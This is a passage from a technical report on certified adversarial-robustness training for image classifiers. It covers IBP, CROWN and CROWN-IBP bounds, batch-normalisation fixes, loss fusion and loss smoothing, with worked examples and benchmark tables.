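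In 2019, Morawiecki and colleagues added the squared widths of every layer's intervals to the IBP loss. After 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their certified accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher than plain IBP's, but the final results were comparable in most settings. Shi and colleagues warn that a width penalty needs batch normalisation to work well, because otherwise training can reduce the penalty by making all the network's outputs small.

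### How much each remedy contributes

Shi and colleagues trained CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 with different combinations of these changes, running each combination five times. The table gives average accuracies, converted from their error rates.

| Batch normalisation | Initialisation | Penalties | Natural, 160 epochs | Certified, 160 epochs | Certified, 70 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
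| None | PyTorch | none | 42.92% | 30.57% | 29.82% |
| Convolutions only | PyTorch | none | 42.79% | 30.79% | 28.88% |
| Before every ReLU | PyTorch | none | 46.20% | 32.99% | 30.12% |
| Before every ReLU | new | none | 45.41% | 32.37% | 30.40% |
| Before every ReLU | new | width | 46.92% | 33.26% | 31.04% |
| Before every ReLU | new | balance | 46.71% | 33.54% | 30.62% |
| Before every ReLU | PyTorch | both | 47.55% | 33.66% | 30.71% |
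| Before every ReLU | new | both | 48.28% | 34.42% | 31.19% |

In the longer schedule of 160 epochs, the largest single gain, 2.2 points of certified accuracy, came from adding one batch-normalisation layer after the hidden fully connected layer, where the intervals grow most. The new initialisation did not help by itself in this schedule, but it added about 0.8 points when both penalties were present. Its effect on the bounds fades quickly. In the first epoch, the logarithm of the total interval growth was 11.56 with the new initialisation and 16.29 without it, and by the fourth epoch it was 11.24 and 11.90. Shi and colleagues expect the initialisation to matter more in deeper networks, where the growth is more severe.

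Their full schedule on CIFAR-10 took 160 epochs, with one at radius 0, 80 of warm-up and 79 at the target radius. The best run certified 34.97% of test images, compared with 33.38% for the best earlier result with a network of this type, which took 2,000 epochs, 900 of them warm-up. By their estimate, total training time fell from about 14.5 hours on four GPUs to 2 hours 40 minutes on one. On Tiny ImageNet, 80 epochs gave a certified accuracy of 17.64%, compared with 15.86% for the best earlier result after 800 epochs.

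Batch normalisation alone accounts for much of this saving. Plain IBP with normalisation before every ReLU certified 32.99% in the same 160 epochs, compared with 31.56%, using IBP bounds, for the network Gowal and colleagues trained for 3,200 epochs. Adding the initialisation and the penalties raised the result by 1.4 points and took about 9% more time.

### Errors in the batch-normalisation code

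Batch normalisation also brought mistakes into the training code. In building the CTBENCH library, Mao and colleagues found two of them in earlier implementations.

The first concerns gradient accumulation. When a batch does not fit in a processor's memory, the program splits it into parts, computes a gradient for each and adds them up before changing the weights. The result should equal the gradient of the whole batch. But the earlier code normalised each part with that part's own mean and standard deviation. These statistics are noisy when they come from only a few images, so the method lost the benefit of a large batch. CTBENCH first runs the entire unperturbed batch through the network to compute the statistics, then uses them for every part. This adds little computation, since an ordinary forward pass takes much less than a full certified training step.

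The second error was changing the statistics within a single step. The code computed the ordinary loss with the mean and deviation of the current batch, but typically ran the attack and computed the robust loss with running averages from earlier batches. The same weights with different statistics form a different network, so the weighted sum of the two losses did not describe any one network. According to Mao and colleagues, this ruled out training on a mixture of the two losses, which κ is meant to control. CTBENCH sets the statistics once per batch and uses them throughout the step, including for attacks. This fix made it possible again to give the ordinary loss a weight of 10 to 30%, which improved both natural and certified accuracy by a large margin at small radii.

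Mao and colleagues say they can't fully separate the effect of these corrections from that of better tuning, because the corrections made new settings possible. In their one comparison, for IBP on MNIST at radius 0.3, the corrected code with the old settings raised certified accuracy only from the published 93.10% to 93.18%. Further tuning raised it to 93.80%.

Batch normalization normally uses running averages at test time, but these lag behind the network's weights. CTBENCH instead recomputes the mean and standard deviation from the training data once training is finished.

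### Overfitting

Networks trained with the published settings often did much better on training images than on new ones. Mao and colleagues therefore added L1 regularisation, a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and increased it until training and validation performance roughly matched. The penalty also narrows the intervals by shrinking the weights.

The gains are modest and depend on the setting. A penalty weight of one millionth raised an IBP-trained network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from 55.45% to 55.99%, but five millionths lowered it to 54.11%. On Tiny ImageNet, the best setting raised it from 19.04% to 19.82%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, even the smallest penalty lowered it from 35.28% to 34.36%, perhaps because the verified loss already keeps the weights small at that radius. Mao and colleagues used one random seed, so differences of a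 few tenths of a point may be chance.

Some newer methods mix attacks into the loss, and their training computations provide no reliable measure for choosing the best version of the network. For these methods, Mao and colleagues use stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights from several points late in training instead of picking one.

### The whole training loop

The pseudocode below combines these parts and uses the CTBENCH settings for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. Adam is a standard optimiser, b is the vector of margin bounds, and `progress` runs from 0 to 1 over the warm-up. Setting `kappa_start` equal to `kappa_end` keeps κ constant.

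```
draw each weight from Normal(mean 0, deviation sqrt(2*pi)/n)

for epoch = 0 to 159:
    rate = 0.0005, times 0.2 from epoch 120, times 0.2 again from 140
    for each batch of 128 images:
        progress = 0 in epoch 0, rises to 1 over epochs 1-80, then stays 1
        eps   = target_eps * ramp(progress)    # exponential, then linear
        kappa = kappa_start + progress * (kappa_end - kappa_start)
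        lam   = 0 if eps == 0 else 0.5 * (1 - eps / target_eps)

        run the whole unperturbed batch; fix all batch-norm statistics

        for each part of the batch that fits in memory:
            clean     = cross_entropy(logits(x), y)
            b, widths = IBP(x, y, eps)
            verified  = cross_entropy(-b, y)   # correct class has score 0
            loss = kappa * clean + (1 - kappa) * verified
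                 + lam * (width_penalty + balance_penalty)
                 + l1 * sum(|weights|)
            add this part's share of the gradient

        clip the gradient to length 10
        update the weights with Adam at the current rate

if the method needs it: use weights averaged over late training
recompute batch-norm statistics on the training data
run the verifier on each test image at the test radius
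```

Shi and colleagues measured 30 seconds per epoch for ordinary training of a CNN7 on CIFAR-10 with one graphics processor. Their version of interval training took 64 seconds per epoch during warm-up and 55 seconds after the penalties were removed.

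## What does CROWN-IBP add?

Better initial weights, batch normalisation and penalties make a network easier for IBP to bound, but IBP still loses cancellations between neurons. CROWN keeps many of them by recording how each neuron depends on the input. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced it as a verifier in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. Running CROWN in full on every training example would take far too long, so the training method CROWN-IBP uses it only for the margins and bounds the hidden layers with IBP.

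### Two lines around an unstable ReLU

Let z be the input of an unstable ReLU, with a lower bound l below 0 and an upper bound u above 0. CROWN encloses the graph of the ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line passes through (l, 0) and (u, u):

ReLU(z) ≤ u (z − l) / (u − l).

The lower line passes through the origin:

ReLU(z) ≥ a z, for any fixed a between 0 and 1.

Every such a gives a sound bound, and CROWN uses the one that minimizes the area between the line and the graph. That area is a l²/2 + (1 − a) u²/2, the sum of two triangles, one on each side of 0. It is linear in a, so its minimum is at one end of the range. CROWN therefore uses the identity line, a = 1, when u is at least −l, and the zero line, a = 0, otherwise. Stable neurons are already linear and need no relaxation.

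Wong and Kolter's fast bound and an equivalent verifier called Fast-Lin use a lower line parallel to the upper one. On 100 random test images, Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN certified a 21% larger l-infinity radius than Fast-Lin on a four-layer MNIST network and a 26% larger one on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, in roughly twice the time. CROWN also handles curved activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, since it only needs a line above the curve and one below it.

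### Substituting the lines backwards

The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. CROWN replaces each output that has a positive weight by its lower line and each output that has a negative weight by its upper line. Both replacements can only lower the sum, so the result is still a sound lower bound. It is now a weighted sum of the inputs to those ReLUs, and these are in turn weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. CROWN repeats the replacement layer by layer until only the network's input remains:

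m(x′) ≥ A·x′ + c for every x′ in the ball.

Finding the minimum of a linear function over the ball takes one line of arithmetic. Each input value moves by ε in the direction that lowers the function, which gives

b = A·x + c − ε Σ |A_j|.

CROWN-IBP combines all the terms for one input value into a single coefficient A_j before taking the absolute value, so contributions with opposite signs can cancel.

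In the hand-worked network at radius 0.6, the inputs to both ReLUs lie between −0.2 and 2.2. Since 2.2 is larger than 0.2, both lower lines are the identity, and

m ≥ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) − 0.4 = 2x1 − 0.4.

The smallest x1 is 0.4, so the lower bound on the margin m is 0.4, which is the true worst case. The upper line is 2.2 (z + 0.2) / 2.4, and substituting it for both neurons gives m ≤ 0.917 (2x1 + 0.4) − 0.4. At x1 = 1.6, this gives an upper bound of 2.9.

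| Bounds on the margin | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | −0.4 | 4.0 |
| Parallel lines (Fast-Lin) | 0.33 | 2.9 |
| CROWN | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| True range | 0.4 | 2.8 |

The tighter bound lowers the verified loss from 0.913 to 0.513. It also gives the optimiser a slope to follow, which the IBP loss lacked at this radius. Raising either weight on x1 by 0.1 raises the CROWN bound by 0.04. Shrinking the two x2 weights together raised the IBP bound from −0.4 to 0.1 but leaves the CROWN bound at 0.4, so training on CROWN alone would do nothing here to narrow the intervals.

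CROWN isn't always the tighter of the two methods. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, work through a network with two hidden layers:

z1 = 2x1 + x2, z2 = −3x1 + 4x2
s1 = 4 ReLU(z1) − 2 ReLU(z2), s2 = 2 ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)
output = −2 ReLU(s1) + ReLU(s2).

At the input (0, 1) with radius 2, the smallest possible output is −33. IBP gives a lower bound of −56. Backward substitution gives −42 if every unstable ReLU uses the zero line as its lower line. With CROWN's area rule it gives −66, worse than IBP. Because z2 ranges from −10 to 18, the rule picks the identity line for ReLU(z2), which allows outputs as low as −10. IBP's lower bound on a ReLU output is never negative. Xu and colleagues note that a relaxation with the zero line is provably tighter than IBP.

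### One backward pass for the margins

Both lines depend on l and u, so CROWN first needs these bounds for every hidden neuron. Full CROWN computes them by treating each hidden neuron as the output and substituting backwards from there. In a network of L layers with n neurons each, this takes about L × n times as much computation as an ordinary forward pass. With seven layers of 1,000 neurons, bounding one image would take about 7,000 times as much computation as classifying it.

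Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, removed most of this work by taking the hidden bounds from IBP. One training step then computes its bounds as follows, where `W` is the last weight matrix with the margins merged in:

```
forward:   IBP gives l and u for every hidden neuron,
           and b_ibp for the margins

backward:  A = W, c = bias of the last layer
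           for each hidden layer, from the last to the first:
               where A > 0, use the neuron's lower line
               where A < 0, use the neuron's upper line
               multiply by the layer's weights to get the new A
               add the constant terms to c

b_crown = A x + c - eps * sum(|A|)
b       = (1 - beta) * b_ibp + beta * b_crown
```

The forward part takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes. The backward part carries one row of coefficients for each class, so it takes about as much as one ordinary pass per class. For MNIST and CIFAR-10 that means ten passes, or nine if the program skips the correct class.

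CROWN-IBP also multiplies matrices in an order that suits graphics processors. It starts from a small matrix with one row per class and passes it through the transposed form of each convolution, which these processors compute quickly. Full CROWN has to multiply the weights of one convolutional layer by those of another, and graphics processors have no efficient operation for this.

Using IBP for the hidden intervals makes CROWN-IBP's bound looser than full CROWN's in deeper networks, because IBP's intervals are wider than necessary. The upper line's height at z = 0 is −ul / (u − l), which grows in proportion when both ends of the interval are scaled up. It is 0.18 for the interval from −0.2 to 2.2 and 1.8 for the interval from −2 to 22. In the hand-worked network, the two methods give the same answer because IBP's intervals are exact for the first hidden layer.

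### From CROWN-IBP bounds to IBP bounds

The last line of the pseudocode takes a weighted average of two sound lower bounds on the margin, so the result is also sound. In the hand-worked network, β = 0.5 gives a bound of 0, halfway between −0.4 and 0.4. Zhang and colleagues start with β = 1 and lower it linearly to 0 while the radius rises to its target. After that, the program trains on plain IBP bounds and skips CROWN's backward pass.

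They chose this schedule to ease the start of IBP training, when the intervals are loosest. With CROWN-IBP bounds, the loss stays in a reasonable range from the start, and the network can gradually learn weights that make the intervals tight. Zhang and colleagues tracked the average difference between the two bounds in one MNIST network and one CIFAR-10 network. CROWN-IBP's bounds were much tighter when the radius began to rise, but the difference was close to 0 by the end of the ramp.

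CROWN-IBP training ends with IBP bounds because IBP had produced better networks than linear relaxations at large radii. Zhang et al. suspected that the relaxations over-regularised the weights. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, where a linear relaxation had beaten IBP, they kept β, the weight on the CROWN-IBP bound, at 1 throughout training and also used that bound for the final proof.

Linear relaxations can be much worse than interval bounds at certifying a network trained with interval bounds. Zhang and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with IBP at radius 0.3. IBP certified 89.32% of the test images, full CROWN 34.74%, and Wong and Kolter's bound 2.23%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures were 26.66%, 17.32% and 8.56%.

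### The original experiments

For their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues used the code and the three network designs from Gowal and colleagues. They trained each network with IBP and with CROWN-IBP, under three schedules for κ, the weight of the ordinary loss. The table shows results for the largest network, using for each method the κ schedule that gave it the best certified accuracy. The accuracies are converted from the error rates in the paper.

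| Benchmark | IBP natural | IBP certified | CROWN-IBP natural | CROWN-IBP certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.92% | 97.25% | 98.83% | 97.76% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.88% | 91.53% | 98.18% | 92.98% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 97.26% | 85.20% | 97.83% | 87.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 60.78% | 44.81% | 71.52% | 53.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.57% | 29.19% | 45.98% | 33.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 31.03% | 21.88% | 33.94% | 23.20% |

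The largest gain is at radius 2/255, where CROWN-IBP never switched to interval bounds. There it only matched the best linear-relaxation result, 53.89% verified accuracy, although its natural accuracy was about three points higher. Losses that mix in attacks have since done much better than both, and *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) reports 63.78% at the same radius.

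On MNIST at radii 0.3 and 0.4, CROWN-IBP and IBP used different training schedules, each chosen to suit the method. With IBP's schedule, CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy was still 92.99% at 0.3 but fell from 87.94% to 87.16% at 0.4, so the schedule accounts for some of its gain over IBP at that radius.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Gowal and colleagues had published a certified accuracy of 31.56% for IBP, higher than the 29.19% in the table. They told Zhang and colleagues that this result had needed an extra loss on PGD attacks, and that IBP certified only 26.48% without it. The rerun in the table did better than 26.48% partly because it lowered the learning rate later in training.

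One good network is weak evidence that a training method is stable, so Zhang and colleagues also trained 18 smaller designs on MNIST and 17 on CIFAR-10. They reported the best, median and worst certified accuracy in each group. The table shows three of these groups, one of ten small MNIST networks and two of eight medium-sized networks.

| Group | Method | Best | Median | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
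| MNIST, 0.3, medium, κ = 0 | IBP | 89.57% | 89.17% | 88.01% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 92.54% | 91.53% | 91.43% |
| MNIST, 0.4, small, κ = 0 | IBP | 83.28% | 81.11% | 62.58% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 84.62% | 81.43% | 75.44% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, medium, κ from 1 to 0.5 | IBP | 25.16% | 24.41% | 2.07% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 26.52% | 25.31% | 23.34% |

In the last two groups, the medians differ by less than a point, but the worst networks differ by 13 and 21 points. CROWN-IBP mainly prevented failed runs there. When the radius rose quickly and the loss had no ordinary term, IBP did not converge reliably on some network designs. Zhang and colleagues also repeated CROWN-IBP training five times for each of ten MNIST networks at four radii, and the standard deviation of certified accuracy stayed below one point.

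CROWN-IBP trained more stably than IBP but took between 1.5 and 3.5 times as long. This is less than the theoretical factor of nine, partly because the backward pass runs only while the radius is rising. On one GPU, a medium-sized CIFAR-10 network took 23 minutes with IBP, 69 minutes with CROWN-IBP and 14 hours with the faster version of Wong and Kolter's method. For one of the MNIST networks, the times were 17 minutes, 61 minutes and 45 hours. On four GPUs, the largest CIFAR-10 network took 11 hours with IBP and 25 hours with CROWN-IBP.

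### Loss fusion

CROWN-IBP's backward pass carries one row of coefficients for each class, so Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes, needs 200 rows for every image. Xu and colleagues tried this on four GPUs with 44 GB of memory in total, and none of their four network designs fit in memory.

Their solution, loss fusion, bounds the loss directly and skips the separate margins. The cross-entropy loss is log S, where

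S = 1 + Σ exp(−m_i), with the sum over every wrong class i.

S is a single number, so the method can treat it as the network's only output. IBP first computes a lower and an upper bound for each margin m. Because exp(−m) is convex, the straight line joining its values at those two bounds lies above it in between. Replacing each exponential with its line gives an upper bound on S that is a constant minus a weighted sum of margins. One backward pass then bounds this sum, however many classes there are. The logarithm of the resulting bound on S is an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

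In the hand-worked network, IBP places the margin between −0.4 and 4.0. Over that range, fusion bounds exp(−m) from above with the line 1.492 − 0.335 (m + 0.4). Backward substitution gives m + 0.4 ≥ 2x1 ≥ 0.8, so S is at most 1 + 1.492 − 0.268 = 2.224, and the loss is at most 0.80. This is lower than the 0.913 from IBP but higher than the 0.513 from CROWN-IBP without fusion. Xu and colleagues proved that fusion never loosens the loss bound if both calculations start from the same margin bounds. In practice the starting bounds differ, because fusion draws its lines from IBP margins. With only two classes, fusion also saves no computation.

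The saving grows with the number of classes. Xu and colleagues measured time per epoch and memory use for a CNN7 with batch normalisation:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 time | CIFAR-10 memory | Tiny ImageNet time | Tiny ImageNet memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.9 s | 4.4 GB | 56.7 s | 4.2 GB |
| IBP | 22.2 s | 7.1 GB | 112.1 s | 7.1 GB |
| CROWN-IBP without fusion | 56.1 s | 20.5 GB | out of memory | out of memory |
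| CROWN-IBP with fusion | 33.4 s | 10.3 GB | 163.3 s | 10.6 GB |

They kept the β schedule, finished training on pure IBP and certified every network with IBP bounds. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the CNN7 reached a certified accuracy of 33.38%, compared with 30.44% for IBP under the same settings. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, their best network, a wide residual network, reached 15.86%, compared with 14.85% for IBP. The same software computes linear bounds for any network built from supported operations, so they could train designs such as DenseNet and ResNeXt without deriving the bounds by hand.

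They also trained on the 64×64 version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and certified 8.73% of the test images at 1/255 with a natural accuracy of 16.23%. Gowal and colleagues had certified 6.13% with IBP. In 2021, Shi and colleagues passed the CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet results with their shorter interval training.

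## Why do looser bounds often train better than tighter ones?

At large radii, CROWN-IBP gets its best results by switching to plain interval bounds before training ends. This is odd, because a tighter bound should guide training better. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect by training the same small MNIST network (one convolutional layer and two fully connected layers) with five relaxations, one per run.

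DeepZ bounds each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines, as Wong and Kolter's method and Fast-Lin do. hBox tracks exactly how neurons depend on the input through weight layers and stable ReLUs, but it encloses the output of each unstable ReLU in an interval, as IBP does.

| Relaxation used in training | Tightness score | Certified accuracy at radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
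| CROWN-IBP, with CROWN's final bounds throughout | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

To score the tightness of each relaxation, Jovanović and colleagues trained the network normally, without bounds. They then tried to certify the test images with each relaxation at 100 radii between 0 and 0.07 and plotted the certified percentage against the radius. The score is the area under that curve, so a relaxation that certified every image at every radius would score 7. They repeated this on seven other networks trained normally or against attacks. CROWN always scored highest and IBP lowest.

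The ranking of these methods does not hold for networks trained with interval bounds, as Zhang and colleagues also found. On the IBP-trained network in the table, CROWN and DeepZ each certified fewer than half of the images, while IBP certified 86.8%.

Each certified accuracy in the table comes from the relaxation that trained the network, so a stronger verifier might certify a higher accuracy. But it could not put CROWN ahead of IBP, because the CROWN-trained network's accuracy under PGD attack was 84.3%, below the 86.8% that IBP certified on the IBP-trained network.

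### Better weights exist, but training misses them

Suppose relaxation A is strictly tighter than relaxation B, meaning that its bounds are tighter on every network. A then certifies at least as many images as B on any weights, including those on which B certifies the most, so A's best result over all possible weights can't be lower than B's. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter relaxation would never do worse.

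hBox is the only one of these relaxations that the theorem compares with IBP. CROWN and DeepZ are usually but not always tighter than IBP, as the figures for the IBP-trained network show. Training with hBox failed to find weights that were better for hBox itself. hBox certified 86.8% of the images on the IBP-trained network but only 83.7% on the network trained with hBox. On a network with five fully connected layers, the corresponding figures were 74.0% and 57.0%.

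This suggests that the optimisation is responsible. However, training lowers the cross-entropy on one set of images, while certified accuracy is measured by counting proofs on another. Even with a perfect optimiser, hBox could therefore do worse than interval training if interval training generalised better, though 17 points is a lot to attribute to that.

### Jumps in the loss

Gradient descent assumes that the slope of the loss says something about nearby weights. This fails where the loss jumps, and CROWN's choice of lower line produces jumps. Jovanović and colleagues show this with a single neuron,

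y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1,

where w is the only weight. The input to the ReLU ranges from l = w − 1 to u = w + 1. CROWN uses the zero line when −l is at least u, which here means when w is 0 or less, and the lower bound on y is then 1. When w is above 0, CROWN switches to the identity line, and the bound becomes w. A tiny increase in w from 0 therefore drops the bound from 1 to almost 0. The true minimum of y is 1 throughout.

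| w | True minimum | IBP | CROWN | DeepZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

IBP is exact here because a single neuron has no terms that could cancel. At w = 0.01, an optimiser following the slope to raise the CROWN bound would increase w, although the bound is much higher at a slightly smaller w.

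hBox jumps when a ReLU changes from unstable to active, because it then replaces an interval with an exact relation. The hand-worked network from the earlier sections shows how large this jump can be. At radius 0.6, raise both weights on x1 together. Below 1.5 the two ReLUs are unstable, and hBox gives the same bound on the margin as IBP, −0.4. At 1.5 both become active, the x2 terms cancel, and the bound jumps to 0.8. Just before the jump the slope with respect to these weights is 0, so gradient descent gets no sign that a proof is close.

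Jovanović and colleagues proved that the bounds from IBP and DeepZ change continuously as the network's weights change. In DeepZ, the upper and lower lines that bound a ReLU merge as it approaches stability, so the relaxation changes gradually as the ReLU goes from unstable to stable.

### A loss that bends

The bound can also be a complicated function of the weights even where it is continuous. Jovanović and colleagues measure this complexity by shifting all first-layer weights by δ along the gradient. The output bound is then a ratio of two polynomials in δ, and they call its highest possible degree the relaxation's sensitivity.

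For IBP the sensitivity is 1, because weight layers and ReLUs only add, scale and clip the interval ends. The bound is made of straight pieces. In DeepZ and CROWN, the upper line has slope u / (u − l), a fraction that itself contains δ, and backward substitution multiplies the slopes of successive layers together. The degree grows as follows for M neurons per layer:

1. The first ReLU layer multiplies a slope of degree 1 by an input of degree 1, which gives degree 2.
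2. The next weight layer adds M fractions with different denominators. Writing them over a common denominator multiplies the degree by M, which gives 2M.
3. At every later ReLU, l and u both have some degree N. The slope then has degree 2N and the output 3N, and the following weight layer multiplies this by M again.

With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the degree can reach 60,000. For CROWN-IBP the limit is 20,100, because l and u come from IBP and stay linear in δ. These worst-case limits do not account for the sizes of the coefficients, and a function of very high degree can still be nearly straight.

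In small examples, both problems led gradient descent to poor solutions. With networks of two hidden layers of ten neurons, the optimiser crossed a jump in CROWN's loss and ended with a worse result than it did using IBP's. With DeepZ's loss, it got stuck at a poor local maximum, although DeepZ was tighter than IBP at every point along the path. Jovanović and colleagues picked these networks from a larger sample because they showed the problems best, so we can't infer from them how often this happens.

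The losses from hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP also jumped in a realistic network, an MNIST network with five fully connected layers, as its first-layer weights shifted. CROWN produced the most jumps. During training, hBox's jumps became rarer as neurons stabilised, while CROWN's loss remained more discontinuous because more of its ReLUs stayed unstable.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) gave a related diagnosis in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, naming the smoothness of the loss as the second factor besides tightness. Jovanović and colleagues object that the supporting theory assumes a loss without jumps, which rules out hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP.

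### How much the two properties explain

The same comparison on other datasets gave much the same ranking. FashionMNIST contains small grey pictures of clothing, and SVHN photographs of house numbers. The radius was 0.3 for MNIST and FashionMNIST and 8/255 for SVHN and CIFAR-10. The last four columns give certified accuracy.

| Relaxation | Continuous | Low sensitivity | MNIST, fully connected | FashionMNIST, convolutional | SVHN, convolutional | CIFAR-10, convolutional |
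|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | yes | 74.0% | 52.0% | 28.9% | 29.0% |
| hBox | no | yes | 57.0% | 47.1% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | no | no | 70.5% | 40.0% | 27.5% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | yes | no | 64.2% | 34.0% | 24.5% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | no | no | 57.3% | 31.5% | 23.4% | out of memory |

IBP is the only relaxation with both good properties, and it has the best result in every column. But the table compares only five relaxations, so any other trait unique to IBP would fit the results equally well. The two properties also don't predict how the other four rank. For example, hBox is well ahead of DeepZ on FashionMNIST but behind it on the fully connected MNIST network.

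Some of the gaps are also sensitive to the random seed and learning rate. The 74.0% for IBP was the best of ten runs with different seeds, and the mean was 70.7%, about the same as CROWN-IBP's single run. When Jovanović and colleagues doubled the learning rate, CROWN-IBP certified 70.3% on that network and IBP 61.1%. On the convolutional MNIST network, however, IBP stayed ahead of CROWN, DeepZ and CROWN-IBP in all eleven variations they tried, including different initial weights, another optimiser and smaller training sets.

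The advantage of looser bounds also depends on the radius. On the fully connected MNIST network at radius 0.1, DeepZ certified 92.5% and CROWN 91.6%, compared with 89.5% for IBP. DeepZ's bounds have the same formula at every radius, and therefore the same sensitivity as defined, so sensitivity cannot be the whole explanation. A smaller ball leaves fewer ReLUs unstable, which may make the loss much better behaved in practice than the worst-case degree suggests.

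The best evidence that jumps do harm comes from a controlled experiment by Jovanović and colleagues. They loosened IBP by widening every interval by an amount ω at each end before each ReLU. They compared this with variants that widen the intervals by less, which makes the bounds strictly tighter, but in steps, which adds jumps to the loss. With ω = 2, the continuous version certified 73.4% of MNIST images on average over four seeds. The variant with the fewest jumps certified 78.3%, so its extra tightness outweighed the jumps. With 100 times as many steps the result fell to 68.0%, and with 1,000 times as many, training failed completely. At ω = 0.01 all versions certified between 85.4% and 86.2%.

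Removing the bad properties from existing relaxations proved difficult. Using the identity line for every unstable ReLU stops CROWN from switching lines. In the single-neuron example, this removes the jump at w = 0 but creates another at w = −1, where the neuron becomes inactive and the bound changes from −1 to 1. Extending the identity line to inactive neurons removes that jump too, but makes the bounds far too loose. Both versions trained worse than ordinary CROWN. Jovanović and colleagues generated many such modifications by combining the possible upper and lower lines, and none beat IBP.

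### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local optima are the problem, one could keep the tight bound and change the loss that the optimiser sees. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss at the current weights θ by its average over nearby weights:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + noise),

where the noise on each weight comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The noise exists only during training, so the finished network is an ordinary one and the verifier treats it as such. They proved that the smoothed loss has no jumps, has derivatives of every order, and has shallower local optima than the original.

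In the single-neuron example with σ = 0.1, the smoothed CROWN bound is 0.85 at w = −0.1, 0.54 at w = 0 and 0.27 at w = 0.1. Smoothing has turned the cliff into a slope, so an optimiser at w = 0.1 now moves left, towards the higher bound. On a small MNIST network, σ = 10⁻⁶ left a bad local minimum in place, 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5 × 10⁻⁴ made the loss almost flat.

Nobody can compute the average exactly, so Balauca and colleagues tried two ways of estimating its slope. Policy Gradients with Parameter-based Exploration (PGPE) compares the loss after adding a random change to the weights with the loss after subtracting that change from the original weights. It does this for 128 random directions and combines them, scaling each by its difference in loss. PGPE also works with verifiers whose bounds have no gradient, because it only compares losses. But 128 directions are few even for their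 smallest standard network, which has about 5,000 weights. Training that network on MNIST took 304 GPU-hours.

Randomized Gradient Smoothing (RGS) averages the ordinary gradients at two randomly perturbed copies of the weights. It doubles the work of each step but was up to 40 times faster than PGPE. However, gradients do not capture jumps in the loss, so averaging them does not give the slope of the smoothed loss. In the single-neuron example at w = 0.1, the smoothed bound rises to the left, but the average gradient points to the right. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS need not follow the smoothed loss when the original has jumps.

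### Where tighter bounds then won

The first test of PGPE used a network with two small convolutional layers. Balauca and colleagues certified every trained network with the same complete verifier, so the comparison doesn't depend on how well each training bound can certify. They use the name DeepPoly for the relaxation this report calls CROWN; the two are mathematically the same. The table gives certified accuracies.

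| Benchmark | IBP, ordinary training | CROWN, ordinary training | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

Under PGPE, CROWN beat IBP on all four benchmarks, but by less than half a point at the two large radii. PGPE also lowered IBP's results by three to four points, so CROWN overtook IBP partly because IBP got worse. At large radii, IBP with ordinary training was still the best method in the table.

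On a still smaller MNIST network, with about 1,100 weights, PGPE could use α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes of CROWN's lower lines to tighten its bounds. At radius 0.1, PGPE with α-CROWN certified 85.15%, compared with 85.00% for PGPE with CROWN and 82.46% for IBP with ordinary training. An epoch with α-CROWN took more than three times as many GPU-hours as one with CROWN.

RGS made it possible to train a network with three convolutional layers and, in its MNIST version, 166,000 weights. The comparison includes the newer methods that mix attacks into the loss, tuned for this network. The last column shows the results of starting RGS from weights already trained with IBP. Balauca and colleagues tried this only at the large radii.

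| Benchmark | IBP | Best method mixing in attacks | CROWN with RGS | CROWN with RGS, from IBP weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.82% | 96.28% | 97.15% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.36% | 53.81% | 54.91% | – |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 13.92% | 18.07% | 19.73% | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 87.71% | 88.68% | 87.04% | 88.69% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.12% | 29.62% | 25.25% | 29.25% |

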